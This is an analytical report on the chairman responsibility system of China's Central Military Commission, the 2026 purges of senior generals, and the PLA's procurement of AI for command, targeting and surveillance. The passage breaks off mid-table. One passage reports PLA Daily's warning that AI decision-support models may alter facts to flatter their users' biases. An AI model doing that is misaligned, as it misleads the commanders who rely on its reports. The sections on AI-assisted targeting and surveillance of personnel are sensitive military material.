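# The Central Military Commission chairman responsibility system and command of China's AI-enabled forces

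## The Party's army and the commission that commands it

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes China's ground, naval, air and missile forces, belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and takes its orders from a small body called the Central Military Commission (CMC). Under a rule known as the chairman responsibility system, the commission's chairman is in charge of all its work and decides every major military question. Xi Jinping, who is also the Party's general secretary, has been chairman since 2012. Before then, by most accounts, the chairman was often not the person running the army. The PLA is now adding artificial intelligence to command, targeting and surveillance, and these systems feed into the chain of command that ends with the chairman. Analysts disagree about whether this makes it harder for a group inside the elite to take control of the army.

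### Whose army it is

In most countries the army serves the state, whichever party governs. Under China's defense law, published by China Daily as *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), the armed forces belong to the people (Article 20) and the Communist Party leads them (Article 21). The Party sees no conflict between the two articles because, in its ideology, it represents the people's interests, so an army that serves the Party also serves the people. Josephine Ma notes in *China's Communist Party and the military* that Chinese officials can treat talk of "nationalizing" the PLA, so that it would serve any elected party, as subversive.

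The slogan for this arrangement, "the Party commands the gun", comes from a wartime speech to the Central Committee by the Party leader Mao Zedong. Mao (1938), in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, said that Chinese parties without troops of their own had got nowhere, and that even the warlords understood that whoever has an army has power. He also forbade Communists to fight for personal military power, and named Zhang Guotao, a rival leader, as an example nobody should follow again. The principle therefore ruled out both an army that picks the Party's leaders and a leader with a private army. Giving one person the last word is a fair protection against generals who want to choose the leadership, but it protects against a private army only as long as that person acts for the Party.

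The Party works inside the army through a cell in every grass-roots unit and through Party committees, political commissars and discipline inspectors. Saunders and Wuthnow (2019), in *Large and In Charge*, a study from the US National Defense University, point out that PLA officers fill all these posts, so the checks work only while those officers are themselves loyal. Some of the officers who were supposed to act as monitors took part in corruption in the promotion system.

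### Two commissions with the same members

Formally there are two Central Military Commissions. The Party's Central Committee chooses one immediately after each Party congress, and the National People's Congress, the state legislature, chooses the other at its first meeting the following March. The Asia Society describes the two as identical, existing in parallel so the commission can oversee defense for both Party and state. Holly Snape, in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*, thinks this is not quite accurate, because new members join the state commission four to six months after the Party one, and the two memberships can differ in the meantime.

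The constitution gives the legislature considerable power over the chairman. In China Daily's English text, Article 62 lets the legislature elect the chairman and Article 63 lets it remove the chairman. The chairman nominates the other members and, under Article 94, answers to the legislature. In practice, though, the army obeys the Party commission. Ma recalls that when Wen Jiabao, then premier and head of the government, tried to mobilize troops for rescue work on the first day of a disaster, the PLA would not move until the commission gave the order the next day. The defense ministry could not have helped, since it mainly deals with foreign countries.

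The chairman is usually the commission's only civilian. The vice chairmen and ordinary members are senior officers, and until Xi's reforms they included the heads of the PLA's four general departments, which ran staff work, political work, logistics and armaments. The constitution does not set the number of members. James Mulvenon, an American specialist on the PLA, points out that the commission formed in 2012 was unusually large, with eleven seats, so the cut to seven in 2017 meant little in itself.

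The commission has since shrunk further. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the commission's Joint Staff Department. State media reported Zhang Youxia's removal from the commission in August, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026). That left Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, a vice chairman who also holds a post in military discipline. In late October the Party raised him to its Politburo, according to the Associated Press report *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (ABC News, 2026).

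### The chairmanship from 1981 to 2012

Deng Xiaoping became chairman in 1981 without also becoming general secretary. Hu Yaobang and then Zhao Ziyang held the Party's top post during those years. In 1987 the Party stopped requiring the chairman to sit on the Politburo Standing Committee, its innermost circle, which allowed Deng to remain chairman. By Snape's count, China had separate Party and military leaders for more than a third of the three decades before Xi, including from 2002 to 2004.

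The state constitution of 1982 established the chairman responsibility system, which set the commission apart from ordinary Party committees, where leadership is meant to be collective. Chien-wen Kou (2017) judges in *Xi Jinping in Command* that the system worked normally under Deng, a civilian with a war record. Deng also wanted the army out of politics. In return, he gave officers wide autonomy over their own affairs and, because defense budgets were tight, permission to run businesses. Saunders and Wuthnow trace much of the later corruption to this bargain.

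Jiang Zemin, chairman from late 1989, had never served in the PLA. His early years in the post illustrate what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma, in which any force strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove that ruler. Yang Baibing headed the army's political department, and he and his half-brother Yang Shangkun firmly controlled the officer corps. Yang Baibing promised that the PLA would "escort" Deng's economic reforms, and his backing helped Deng defeat conservative opponents in early 1992. But he might use the same influence against Jiang in a later Party dispute, once Deng was dead or too ill to intervene.

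Deng acted before that could happen. At the Party congress of October 1992, Yang Baibing gained a seat on the Politburo but lost all his military posts, and several generals close to him went to less important commands. The congress also abolished Yang's office of CMC secretary-general, which had handled the commission's daily business. Two aging officers, Liu Huaqing and Zhang Zhen, became vice chairmen together so that no one officer could gather too much power.

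This removed a dangerous general, but a civilian chairman still depended on soldiers for nearly everything he knew about the army. Kou treats this as a principal–agent problem, the difficulty of controlling a subordinate who knows more about the job and may want different things. Jiang and his successor Hu Jintao had no military experience and no equivalent of the civilian staff that helps an American defense secretary supervise the armed forces. Jaehwan Lim adds in *Solving What Principal-Agent Problem?* that the general staff drafted China's military strategy, and that a commission whose members were all officers except the chairman then adopted it.

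Two weapons tests suggest how little information reached Hu. The PLA destroyed a satellite in January 2007, and the foreign reaction appeared to catch him unprepared. In January 2011 it flew a new stealth fighter while the US defense secretary was visiting Beijing. Saunders and Wuthnow allow for several explanations, but think the most convincing is that nobody had kept Hu and his advisers informed of the tests' details and timing. They do not think the army had gone rogue.

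### The Guo and Xu precedent

The most important officers of Hu's time were the vice chairmen Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou. Jiang had brought both onto the commission in 1999, partly, Kou argues, to keep some influence over the army after retiring as general secretary. Guo handled military command and building up the forces, while Xu handled political work and personnel, including evaluations and assignments. Both were deeply involved in selling promotions, and many officers may have owed their posts to bribes. The 1992 arrangement had relied on paired vice chairmen to keep any one officer from growing too strong, but it offered no protection if the two cooperated, and in Kou's account the collaboration between Guo and Xu reduced Hu to a figurehead.

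Both men were purged under Xi, Xu in 2014 and Guo in 2015. In late 2014 the military press began to promote the "CMC chairman responsibility system" as though it were new, although the phrase had been in the constitution for decades. Mulvenon, in *The Yuan Stops Here*, found that writers were contrasting it with a "vice-chairman responsibility system" under Jiang and Hu, a jibe implying that both chairmen had been at the mercy of the professional officers beneath them. A Party journal later turned the jibe into a formal accusation that Guo and Xu had "nullified and weakened" the chairman's system and put the armed forces "in a very precarious situation". Mulvenon (2022) quoted the accusation to a US congressional commission in *CCP Decision-Making and the 20th Party Congress*.

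This account calls for caution because it comes from the people who purged the vice chairmen, and it suited a new chairman who wanted more authority than Hu had. Snape observes that the Party applies its rules retrospectively, so practices it later condemned may have counted as legitimate at the time. Hu may have simply delegated power to the vice chairmen, or he may have been unable to command officers who owed their careers to Jiang. Kou also mentions a plot to replace Xi, but only as a report. The evidence for the trade in promotions is much stronger.

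Lim emphasizes the design of the commission more than the two men's ambitions. A lone civilian who has the final say but no independent way to monitor the army will rely on a few senior officers, who will then run it in practice. If that is right, new rules about who decides (Xi has issued many since 2012) can solve only part of the problem. The chairman also needs to know what the army is doing without having to ask the generals.

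### Mechanization, informatization and intelligentization

The PLA uses three terms for its modernization. Mechanization means equipping units with modern vehicles, ships, aircraft and other machines. Informatization means connecting those units through sensors, computers and networks, so that commanders can share a picture of the battle and coordinate forces across services. Intelligentization means building AI into weapons, command and support, so that software helps interpret the picture, propose what to do or steer weapons. The stages overlap. At the 2017 Party congress, as Mulvenon recounts, Xi called for mechanization to be basically complete and for major progress in informatization by 2020. For control of the army, the change from informatization to intelligentization matters most. A network can carry reports past an obstructive general, but someone still has to read and interpret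 them. AI could do some of that work, which would make the chairman less dependent on senior officers and more dependent on the people who build and run the software.

### What factional capture means

Factional capture occurs when a group inside the elite gains control of the armed forces, or of the chairman's authority over them, against the chairman's will or in the chairman's absence. The group already has rank, access and a claim to be giving lawful orders. In a coup by outsiders, by contrast, the people seizing the state have no place in the leadership and must first get past its defenses. In a mutiny, soldiers refuse to obey but need not plan to command anyone else, as in 1989, when some PLA units refused orders to disperse the student protesters around Tiananmen. In a purge, the leader removes officers, as Mao removed the defense minister Peng Dehuai.

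Real cases are harder to classify because the winner usually decides what to call them. Saunders and Wuthnow list Lin Biao, Mao's defense minister after Peng, among officers who grew so powerful that Mao had to purge them. The Party says Lin was plotting an armed coup. The events of 2026 are also hard to classify. The army's newspaper accused Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli of having "seriously trampled upon" the chairman responsibility system, which, taken literally, means something close to capture. Matthew Johnson (2026), in *Late Stalinism in Beijing*, instead interprets their fall as a purge. In his view, Zhang posed no factional challenge to Xi but was dangerous because he embodied a chain of command older than Xi's reforms.

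Guo and Xu are the closest example of a successful capture in the PLA's recent history, though an imperfect one because nobody outside the leadership knows how far Hu objected. Without using force, they controlled appointments and the daily running of the army while Hu kept the title of chairman. This took years in office and a large number of officers who owed them something, because a faction in an army run by people has to win over a great many of them.

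A faction might not need to win over the army's officers if it could take over the chairman's office or the systems the chairman uses to receive information and issue orders. Officers who stayed loyal to the chairman's orders would then be obeying the faction. It is unclear whether adding AI to a chain of command that ends in one office would make the army harder to capture or reduce how much of it a faction would need to capture.

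## What the chairman responsibility system requires

The chairman's authority rests on one line in the state constitution and on a large body of Party and military rules, most of them secret. Snape writes that the authorities have issued or revised dozens of documents under Xi. She could read only a few in full and reconstructed the others from press briefings, official news reports and articles by Chinese military scholars. The evidence is therefore better on what the rules require than on how closely officers follow them.

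### From one line to a body of rules

Under Article 93 of the constitution, in the English text Mulvenon quotes, the CMC "directs the armed forces of the country" and its chairman "has overall responsibility for the commission". The article does not list the decisions that belong to the chairman or limit what the vice chairmen may do alone, so Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou could run the army for years without any change to the law. The article also covers only the state commission. The Party's charter, which governs the commission the army obeys, had no such clause until 2017.

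Xi began adding the missing detail in November 2012, the month he became chairman. At its first executive meeting that month, the new commission revised its internal Work Rules to include the principle that the chairman is in charge. In 2014 an official "opinion", an instruction on how to carry out a policy, introduced three working mechanisms for the system. When the slogan appeared throughout the military press late that year, the system already had some procedures behind it or soon acquired them.

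In October 2017 the Party congress wrote the system into the Party charter. Snape thinks this closed a legal loophole, since the Party and state commissions do not change their members at the same time. She also thinks Xi has used the doctrine to discredit the old practice of splitting the two top jobs. About two weeks after the congress, the commission issued a second opinion, on deepening the system throughout the armed forces. Mulvenon, in *The Cult of Xi*, quotes its demand that the troops follow the chairman's command, "enabling Chairman Xi to feel assured". Under a circular issued around the same time, the army should "never worry him".

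In 2018, the commission issued a package of regulations to enforce the chairman responsibility system and sent six inspection teams to check whether units were fully implementing it. Failure to comply is now a punishable offence, and according to Snape, this includes violating the spirit of the principle as well as the specific procedures. An officer who questions one of Xi's military reforms could face a charge of disloyalty.

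The army revised its disciplinary regulations in 2017 and made them stricter in late 2025. *Chinese military issues new rules to 'prioritise strict political discipline'* (2025), a South China Morning Post story carried by The Star, quotes an unnamed analyst who thought the 2017 text responded to trouble during the reforms and targeted people who had bad-mouthed the leadership, carried out orders passively or hurt the army's image. The analyst thought the leaders wanted the new version to make corruption and breaches of discipline less likely.

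### What needs the chairman's approval

The commission has never published its Work Rules. For their contents Snape relies on a 2018 article by Ou Jianping in the Chinese journal *China Leadership Science*. According to Ou, the chairman must approve:

- troop operations and command
- the appointment and removal of senior officers, and any rewards and punishments that fall to the commission
- significant changes to organization and staffing
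- the military budget and final accounts, spending on major projects and the disposal of major assets
- the development and import of major weapons and equipment
- major military activities and important exchanges with foreign forces
- executive and expanded meetings of the commission, and their agendas
- trips out of Beijing by vice chairmen and other members to inspect troops

The chairman must also review and sign every official document that goes out in the commission's name. The chairman runs the commission's meetings, or a vice chairman runs them on the chairman's instructions. The vice chairmen's role is to "assist the work of the Chairman".

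The rule about trips probably does as much to prevent another Guo or Xu as the rule about troop operations, though it may look petty by comparison. A vice chairman who can call a meeting, set its agenda, issue documents in the commission's name and tour the units to see how they carry them out has most of what he needs to run the army himself. The Work Rules require a signature before each of those steps. They also give the chairman a record of where the other members go and which commanders they visit.

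Snape believes the commission revised the Work Rules again just after the 2017 congress. Ou's list, published in 2018, may therefore describe the newer version, and some of the powers on it may not go back to 2012.

A list this long also demands more attention than one chairman can give. Saunders, in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, applies to Xi what he calls his own first theorem, that "the scarcest resource in government is high-level attention". Xi heads the Party and the state as well, and cannot study every weapons program and every general's file. Somebody has to decide which papers reach him, in what order and with what advice. If he reads only summaries before signing, he still depends on the people who wrote them.

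### Three mechanisms

The 2014 opinion was meant to address this through three mechanisms: requesting instructions and reporting back, supervision and inspection, and information services.

Requesting instructions is an old Party practice that Xi has revived across the Party and the state. When the Party committee of a large unit faces a question above its authority, it must put the question to a designated higher Party organization, wait for an answer, act on it and report what happened. This informs higher levels about problems on the ground and makes it harder for the lower committee to claim it had no guidance. Snape notes that too many requests can cause logjams. Officers who fear a charge of disloyalty have a strong reason to send more of them, including on matters they could settle themselves.

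Under supervision and inspection, inspectors check whether units have carried out a decision, review the results and oversee corrections. In the version that Mulvenon found in the military press in 2015, their job was to trace resistance to the chairman's instructions back to its source and remove it. The 2018 tour is the clearest known case. Asia Society's *Military* (2024) notes that the first-ranked vice chairman usually heads the commission's leading group for inspection work. Zhang Youxia, who was first-ranked vice chairman until January 2026, would normally have led these inspections, and he was later accused of obstructing the chairman.

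Information services are meant to send the chairman more reports through better regulated channels, after staff verify them and select the useful ones. This part of the system is the most relevant to a problem Hu had, when nobody seems to have kept him informed about weapons tests. It also gives a small staff the most influence, because verifying and selecting reports takes judgment. The commission's General Office manages its administration and information flow, and the Asia Society calls it an important center of Xi's power. Zhong Shaojun, Xi's longtime civilian aide, served there as his eyes and ears. Saunders infers that the people who were supposed to monitor the army, probably including Zhong, eventually became corrupt themselves. It is unknown whether anyone in the office also slanted what Xi read.

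### How the 2016 reforms shortened the chain

Better reports would have helped the chairman little if the same powerful officers still stood between him and the troops. Before 2016, the commission's orders passed through the four general departments and then the seven military regions. Snape cites an earlier study by Wuthnow and Saunders, which found that senior officers in the departments were "not always responsive to orders from the center".

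Xi split the four departments into 15 bodies under the commission. Three of these, for joint staff work, political work and discipline inspection, rank equal to a theater command, and the others rank lower. Five theater commands replaced the seven regions. Space War's *Xi consolidates military control* (2016), an AFP report, describes state television repeatedly showing Xi presenting flags to the new commands' leaders. The commands came directly under the commission.

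The reformers' slogan for the division of labor, according to NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defense ministry, was that the commission manages everything, the theaters direct operations and the services build forces. This creates two chains of command. Operational orders go from the commission to a theater headquarters and then to the units. Orders on administrative matters such as training and equipment go from the commission to a service headquarters, for example the navy's, and then to the same units. The reforms removed the service chiefs from the operational chain and abolished the general departments, so two groups of officers who might have blocked a wartime order no longer handle it.

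Jamestown Foundation's *The New PLA Joint Headquarters and Internal Assessments of PLA Capabilities* connects the reform with two aims. The reform concentrated final authority in the commission and was also supposed to fix weaknesses in readiness and in the services' ability to fight together. These aims are compatible, but Xi's motives are hard to infer from the new structure because a leader who cared only about winning wars would also have wanted joint headquarters and fewer layers.

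#### The Joint Operations Command Center

The CMC's Joint Operations Command Center is at the top of the operational chain. Xi inspected it on 20 April 2016, wearing a camouflage uniform without rank insignia, with every member of the commission present. State media announced a new title for him, commander-in-chief of the center. Mulvenon describes him sitting on a dais facing a room full of officers. Xi heard a report from the center's staff, then video briefings from each of the five theater commanders.

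Outside observers disagreed about what the title meant. The China scholar You Ji called it a symbol of ultimate command and control. Andrei Chang, who edits a defense magazine, thought it "more political than military" and did not expect Xi to run the army from day to day. Mulvenon took the uniform as a sign of weakness, arguing that leaders in countries with secure civilian control feel no need to dress as soldiers. The center's later position in the hierarchy is better evidence than the ceremony. The center first came under the commission's Joint Staff Department. As far as Snape can tell, it moved out at some point before 2022 and became subordinate to the commission alone. After that, the chief of the joint staff, a post Liu Zhenli held until his fall, no longer stood between Xi and the center. A general still has to run the center when Xi is elsewhere. CCAS, an Indian research group,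 lists Lieutenant General Dong Li as one of its deputy directors.

#### Civilians outside the chain

The reforms took power from civilians as well as from the generals, who are the focus of most accounts. The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force of up to a million people that deals with riots and terrorism and includes the coast guard, used to answer in part to the Party secretaries who run China's provinces. A 2018 reorganization put the force under the commission alone. The premier still chairs a body that plans the use of civilian resources in wartime, but its working office is inside the military.

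As chairman, Xi is now in practice the only civilian who can order armed units to move. A provincial leader can no longer use the armed police in a political quarrel, which makes one kind of plot harder. No other civilian official has to agree to an order, or even know about it, before it goes out.

The most recent change was to the networks that carry orders. In April 2024 Xi disbanded the Strategic Support Force, which had handled space, cyber and electronic warfare, and replaced it with separate forces for information support, space and cyberspace, all directly under the commission. The Asia Society thinks he probably did this to give top leaders more control over how the rest of the PLA uses these capabilities.

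### One order down, one report up

The PLA does not publish the route of a real order, but the rules and the layout of its headquarters imply most of it. For example, the theater command or Beijing may propose sending ships and aircraft to the waters around Taiwan, but the Work Rules require Xi's approval because the decision involves troop operations. The Joint Operations Command Center then passes the order to the Eastern Theater Command in Nanjing, which covers the Taiwan Strait and the East China Sea.

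A commander and a political commissar, both uniformed officers, lead the theater together. Their headquarters turns the order into a plan and assigns tasks to the theater's own navy and air force branches, which direct the ships and squadrons. Those branches also answer to their service headquarters in Beijing, but the theater leads operations. Party rules on the military now recognize theater Party organizations as a separate type. According to Snape, this makes it possible to shift the Party's lines of command within a theater for a "battle task", so that it is clear which committee a unit answers to during the mission.

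Units report through the theater headquarters to the command center, where the theater commander may brief Xi directly, as all five theater commanders did in 2016. Party committees report separately on how they have carried out their instructions, and inspectors may later file their own reports. If these channels stay independent, Xi can compare the reports, and a theater commander who hides a failure risks a commissar or an inspector reporting it.

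The reports may not be independent of one another. Officers write nearly all of them, and many of these officers have served together and have similar reasons to avoid bad news. A few people in Beijing then sort the reports before Xi sees them. The reforms removed the middle of the chain, where Guo and Xu were strongest, but changed little about how reports are written or sorted.

### Slogan or working machinery

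When Mulvenon examined the system in 2015, he took it for a political slogan. The phrase had appeared in more than a hundred articles on political work since the previous October, but he found no case of writers applying it to wartime command, doctrine and planning, or promotions, as he would have expected in a full personality cult like North Korea's. The closest was a short passage about "efficient" command. He concluded that Xi was tightening political control without interfering in officers' professional work. He also saw a risk for Xi, because a leader who claims all the responsibility has no collective leadership to share the blame.

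Snape, writing in 2026, describes the system as a working set of procedures for getting information to the chairman, making his decisions binding and checking that officers carry them out. She uses this account to dispute a common view of the January investigations, that Xi damaged his own decision-making by removing the commission's most experienced soldiers. She argues that the commission had already lost much of its influence, that the theater commands now hold much of the expertise needed in battle, and that the general departments that once obstructed decisions are gone. She concedes that outsiders cannot tell whether the procedures for informing the chairman work as intended.

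This disagreement is partly due to timing, since Mulvenon's article came out before the 2016 reforms and he later moved some way toward Snape's position. In *The Cult of Xi* he cites a defense analyst with apparently excellent sources, who said that Xi was at the commission's building at least twice a week and proposed some of the plans himself, while the other members merely passed them. The analyst also thought that bringing the general departments' functions into the commission had made the chairman's system more important for command in peacetime, crisis and war. Mulvenon repeats this but also asks whether foreign observers are "too influenced by the press releases".

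They also used different sources. Mulvenon had newspaper articles, while Snape had regulations and Chinese commentary on them. If Ou's list goes back to 2012, then troop operations and senior appointments already needed Xi's approval when Mulvenon was writing, and the newspapers didn't report it. If those items date from 2017, Mulvenon may have been right about 2015.

Saunders's position falls between these two and fits the evidence better. He thinks Xi used the system to claim a right to make every military decision, but for years did not fully use that right. Under the older understanding between Party and army, which scholars call "conditional compliance", the Party leaves military business to the officers and the officers stay loyal in return. Promotions are the best test of Saunders's view, because they are on Ou's list and outsiders can observe them. Joel Wuthnow, an American specialist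 on the PLA, found that each part of the force kept receiving its proportional share of senior posts, and that generals who waited their turn eventually got a chance at the top jobs. Xi approved the appointments, but the army's own customs had largely produced the pool of candidates. Saunders thinks the latest removals may have ended that restraint.

If the chairman responsibility system is mostly a slogan, a faction trying to capture the army still needs a large following among officers, as Guo and Xu had. If the system works in practice, the chairman's signature matters more, and so do the offices that bring him papers and send out his orders. The record since 2012 suggests a gradual move from slogan toward working system, with the largest steps in 2016 and 2026.

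### The charge against Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli

The army's newspaper published an editorial accusing Zhang and Liu on the evening of 24 January 2026, the day the investigations became public, and printed it on the front page the next morning (PLA Daily, 2026). The editorial made five charges, each beginning with the word "seriously". It said Zhang and Liu had betrayed the trust of the Party's leadership, trampled on and damaged the chairman responsibility system, encouraged political and corruption problems that endangered the Party's hold on the army and on power, harmed the commission's standing, and shaken the political basis of unity among the troops.

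The editorial gives no examples, such as an order the two men ignored, a report they held back or an officer they promoted without approval. Most of it, including the headline, is about the fight against corruption. Jiang Chenglong's (2026) *'Zero tolerance' in anti-graft war* also put the corruption first for China Daily's foreign readers, along with the "tremendous damage" the two had supposedly done to building combat capability.

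Under the rules, "trampling" on the system could mean many things. A vice chairman might have settled appointments privately, or a chief of staff might have moved troops or issued papers without a signature. Openly doubting one of Xi's reforms might have been enough. The Party had accused Guo and Xu of hollowing out and weakening the system. The new verbs suggest something more defiant, but the wording is weak evidence. Snape points out that the Party tailors its rules to each case, to explain a removal its leaders have already decided on and make it look legitimate. Saunders cannot tell whether Xi's main worry was corruption, loyalty, slow response to his orders or the army's failure to become the force he wanted.

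The editorial is therefore poor evidence of what Zhang and Liu did, but it suggests how the leadership now ranks offences, because it lists those against the chairman responsibility system before corruption. If the charge is true in any form, the system failed for an unknown period among the officers closest to the chairman, where thirteen years of rules should have made it strongest.

### Who is left on the commission

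The commission that took office in 2022 had seven seats, for the chairman, two vice chairmen and four ordinary members. In February 2026, Arab News' *China's Xi makes rare public reference to recent military purges* described it as a committee of two, Xi and Zhang Shengmin. Zhang Shengmin had risen from ordinary member to vice chairman, and nobody had filled his old seat.

Xi has filled posts below the commission since then. On 3 July he promoted Zhang Shuguang, a veteran anti-corruption officer, to general and made him head of the military's top discipline body, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese President Xi Jinping appoints new military anti-corruption chief* (2026). He also promoted Wang Gang to general that day, and AsiaOne's *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes 2 generals* (2026) presents both promotions as part of an effort to rebuild a depleted command.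 Neither man joined the commission. The reports on the discipline body do not quite agree. In late October the Associated Press story carried by ABC News still listed Zhang Shengmin as the body's deputy secretary, which would put a vice chairman of the commission under a newly promoted general.

The Central Committee's October plenum, which raised Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, confirmed the earlier removals but added no members. State media had reported no new members by 18 November, when China Military's *Senior official calls for tougher oversight to root out corruption* (2026) still gave Zhang's title as vice-chairman. The story covers an article in which Zhang called for military and civilian anti-corruption authorities to share information and act together. This would be a modest break with custom, because the PLA has mostly policed itself and, as Saunders notes, has drawn much of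 its bureaucratic power from keeping military information secret.

The Work Rules allow Xi to have a vice chairman chair commission meetings in his place. There is now only one vice chairman, Zhang Shengmin, who joined the commission in 2017 as head of its discipline inspection body. Nobody on the commission now represents the Joint Staff Department or a theater command, so Xi has to get advice on operations from officers who are not members, such as the theater commanders and the staff of the Joint Operations Command Center.

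## The AI the army is seeking for command, targeting and surveillance

The officers who now advise Xi on operations know only what their staffs have pieced together about a battle. The PLA was looking for software to do part of that work well before the investigations of January 2026. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reports that Xi told the Politburo in July that the army should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an "intelligent military system". The speech gives little idea of what the army already has. The army's purchasing notices are the best public evidence of what it wants.

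### What the purchasing notices can show

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The PLA made the requests public to attract bids, especially from companies that had not worked for it before.

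To find the requests, the researchers searched a larger collection of procurement documents for AI keywords and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a language model, to classify each document as related to AI or not. Their broad definition of AI included software that learns or makes decisions, autonomous vehicles, specialized chips and data labeling, but excluded medical systems. They also used the model to translate the documents into English. They then read a large subset, consulting the original Chinese, and picked out the requests on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

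The figure of 9,000 is therefore not a count of requests for command or targeting software. Probasco and colleagues did not count notices by purpose, because some were vague and others covered several tasks. They report only where requests seemed to cluster. Outsiders cannot easily check their reading, because the notices are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually due to their sensitivity.

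The collection leaves out classified purchases, which probably include the systems closest to the top of the chain of command. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets and many set deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably for prototypes. Readers also cannot tell from a request whether any company built a working system or whether the army adopted it. The study is a good guide to what various parts of the PLA thought worth trying at modest expense in those two years.

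### From world events to a swarm of aircraft

Many of the requests were for AI decision support systems, software that fuses data, proposes options or ranks targets for a human who decides. The PLA wanted them at every level of command.

At the strategic level, the army sought software to collect news, social media posts and business data to predict social unrest, political tensions and natural disasters. In one notice, it asked for a tool that would sort past events of a given type by time, place and circumstances and predict how such events would develop. In another, it apparently wanted several large AI models to work together on video, images, speech and text from news and government sources.

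These tools rely on open sources, so they could give a leader an account of a crisis that no general had written. That would help with the problem Hu had, but only if the software does not slant its answers toward what the reader wants to hear. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 PLA Daily described the risk that AI models may alter facts to match their users' biases as a "severe threat".

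One level down, the PLA wanted planning aids to help allocate resources, set military objectives and coordinate forces across air, sea, land, space and cyberspace. At least one was meant to help operational-level commanders, who in China would include theater commanders, plan responses to "major international and domestic events". A tool for planning responses to domestic unrest would also be useful to whoever commanded the army during a struggle over the leadership.

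At the tactical level, the PLA requested software that automatically correlates intelligence from several sources by target location, so that a radar contact, a radio signal and a satellite photograph of the same place would appear to the commander as one object. It also requested a "collaborative tactical cloud", a shared network through which scouts and weapons in different services could support one another with little delay. Another request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The study discusses this request alongside others for autonomous systems, so most of the aircraft would presumably be drones.

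Much of this effort was directed at the United States. Probasco and colleagues found many requests for tools to find ships and submarines, including software to recognize underwater sounds and build three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. Other requests were for tools to work out satellites' orbits or interfere with their signals. They add that the PLA sees decision support partly as a remedy for weak officers, but an army confident in its officers would still want most of the tools requested.

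### Watching bases, phones and accounts

The surveillance requests relate more closely to control of the army. For its bases, the PLA sought license plate readers, fingerprint scanners, face recognition that works on people wearing masks, and systems that identify people by their gait. One request was for over 250 drones, over 130 pairs of translation glasses, and more than 1,000 cameras, including "wearable pinhole" models. Another included visitor terminals that could exchange information with a police network in real time.

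One notice required storage for at least five million faces and five million vehicles. The PLA has about two million active members, so the buyer may have expected to record many people outside it. A system like this would log who entered a headquarters and when, and investigators could use those records to reconstruct meetings between officers.

The requests for monitoring phones went further into people's private lives. One was for a tool to recover deleted information, extract cloud data from apps the owner had removed, search WeChat and Alipay payment records for signs of gambling, and automatically recognize "illegal" images. Another was for an AI tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people, including their posts on WeChat, Weibo and the video app Douyin, and to track gambling, gaming and the use of VPNs, which can get around China's internet controls. A third was for a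 tool to score "personnel" by the number or severity of the dangerous websites where they had registered, and give early warning about them.

The study could not establish whether soldiers were the targets of this digital surveillance. The word "personnel" and the interest in gambling, online loans and pornography, all of which can expose someone to blackmail, would fit a program to find security risks inside the PLA. But the same tools would also work on Chinese civilians or foreign spies, and the notices do not make clear who the "users" were. There is reasonable evidence that the PLA wants to watch people on and around its bases, but only suggestive evidence that it wants to use AI to monitor its own members' phones and accounts.

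Even if soldiers are the targets, the tools described in the study would more easily identify a lieutenant with gambling debts than a faction of generals. Guo and Xu built their following through promotions and favors, which do not require a risky app or a foreign website. The closest example to a faction-finding tool was a platform to map hierarchies, social circles and communication patterns in online networks, which the PLA apparently wanted for influence operations. Similar software could map the officer corps, but the study gives no example of the PLA requesting it for that purpose.

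### One target, from sensor to strike

The PLA has not published its procedure for approving an AI-assisted strike, but a product from the Chinese arms company Norinco gives some idea of how one might work. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025) describes Norinco's Intelligent Precision Strike System, which the PLA used in an exercise. According to a Norinco video at the Zhuhai air show, the system did almost everything by itself except give the commands to fire. The video was sales material, so it is better evidence of the intended division of labor between people and the system than of how well the system works.

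Suppose a PLA brigade is looking for a mobile missile launcher during a war. Xi has already approved the operation, and the theater command has assigned the brigade an area and presumably set some limits on what it may attack. American doctrine divides what follows into six steps.

**Find.** The software sends out drones and searches their video for possible launchers. Satellites could also provide the first sighting. *China touts AI 'brain' to speed up satellite targeting* (Kong, May 2026) describes a research system in which AI agents analyze satellite images. Its developers said it cut analysis time and could get past obstacles without human help.

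In the "fix" stage, the software compares the video with other data, such as radar or radio signals, to decide whether the object is a launcher and exactly where it is. It could mistake a truck or a decoy for a launcher, and the crews of real launchers will try to hide them. The PLA has asked for software that can see through camouflage. A human analyst could check the identification, but Defense One's account does not mention such a check.

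**Track.** The drones follow the launcher while the software updates its position.

The system draws up a strike plan, assigns a weapon and sends the firing information to the unit that will use it. An officer may review the plan, but by then the software has discarded most of the alternatives. If there are several targets and only a few missiles, the software's ranking of the targets may largely determine which ones the officer attacks.

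At the engagement stage, a person gives the command to fire. This is consistent with PLA Daily's insistence that final authority stays with a human commander, as documented in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026). Defense One does not report that person's rank or how long they have to decide. An officer with ten seconds and one recommended target may do little more than confirm what is on the screen.

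Drones assess the damage, and the system can carry out follow-up strikes. It is unclear whether a person must approve each one separately. If not, one command could authorize several attacks.

Most of the targeting requests in the CSET study were for finding, fixing and tracking, and a few were for assessing damage. The evidence that China is automating the choice of weapon comes mainly from products such as Norinco's. None of the six steps has to take place at the brigade, however. With suitable networks, each could move up to Beijing or further down to a smaller unit:

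| Step | Moved up to Beijing | Moved down to the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A national center chooses search areas for satellites and long-range drones | The unit searches with its own drones |
| Fix | Central analysts and software compare sources from every service | Software on the drone identifies the target from its own sensors |
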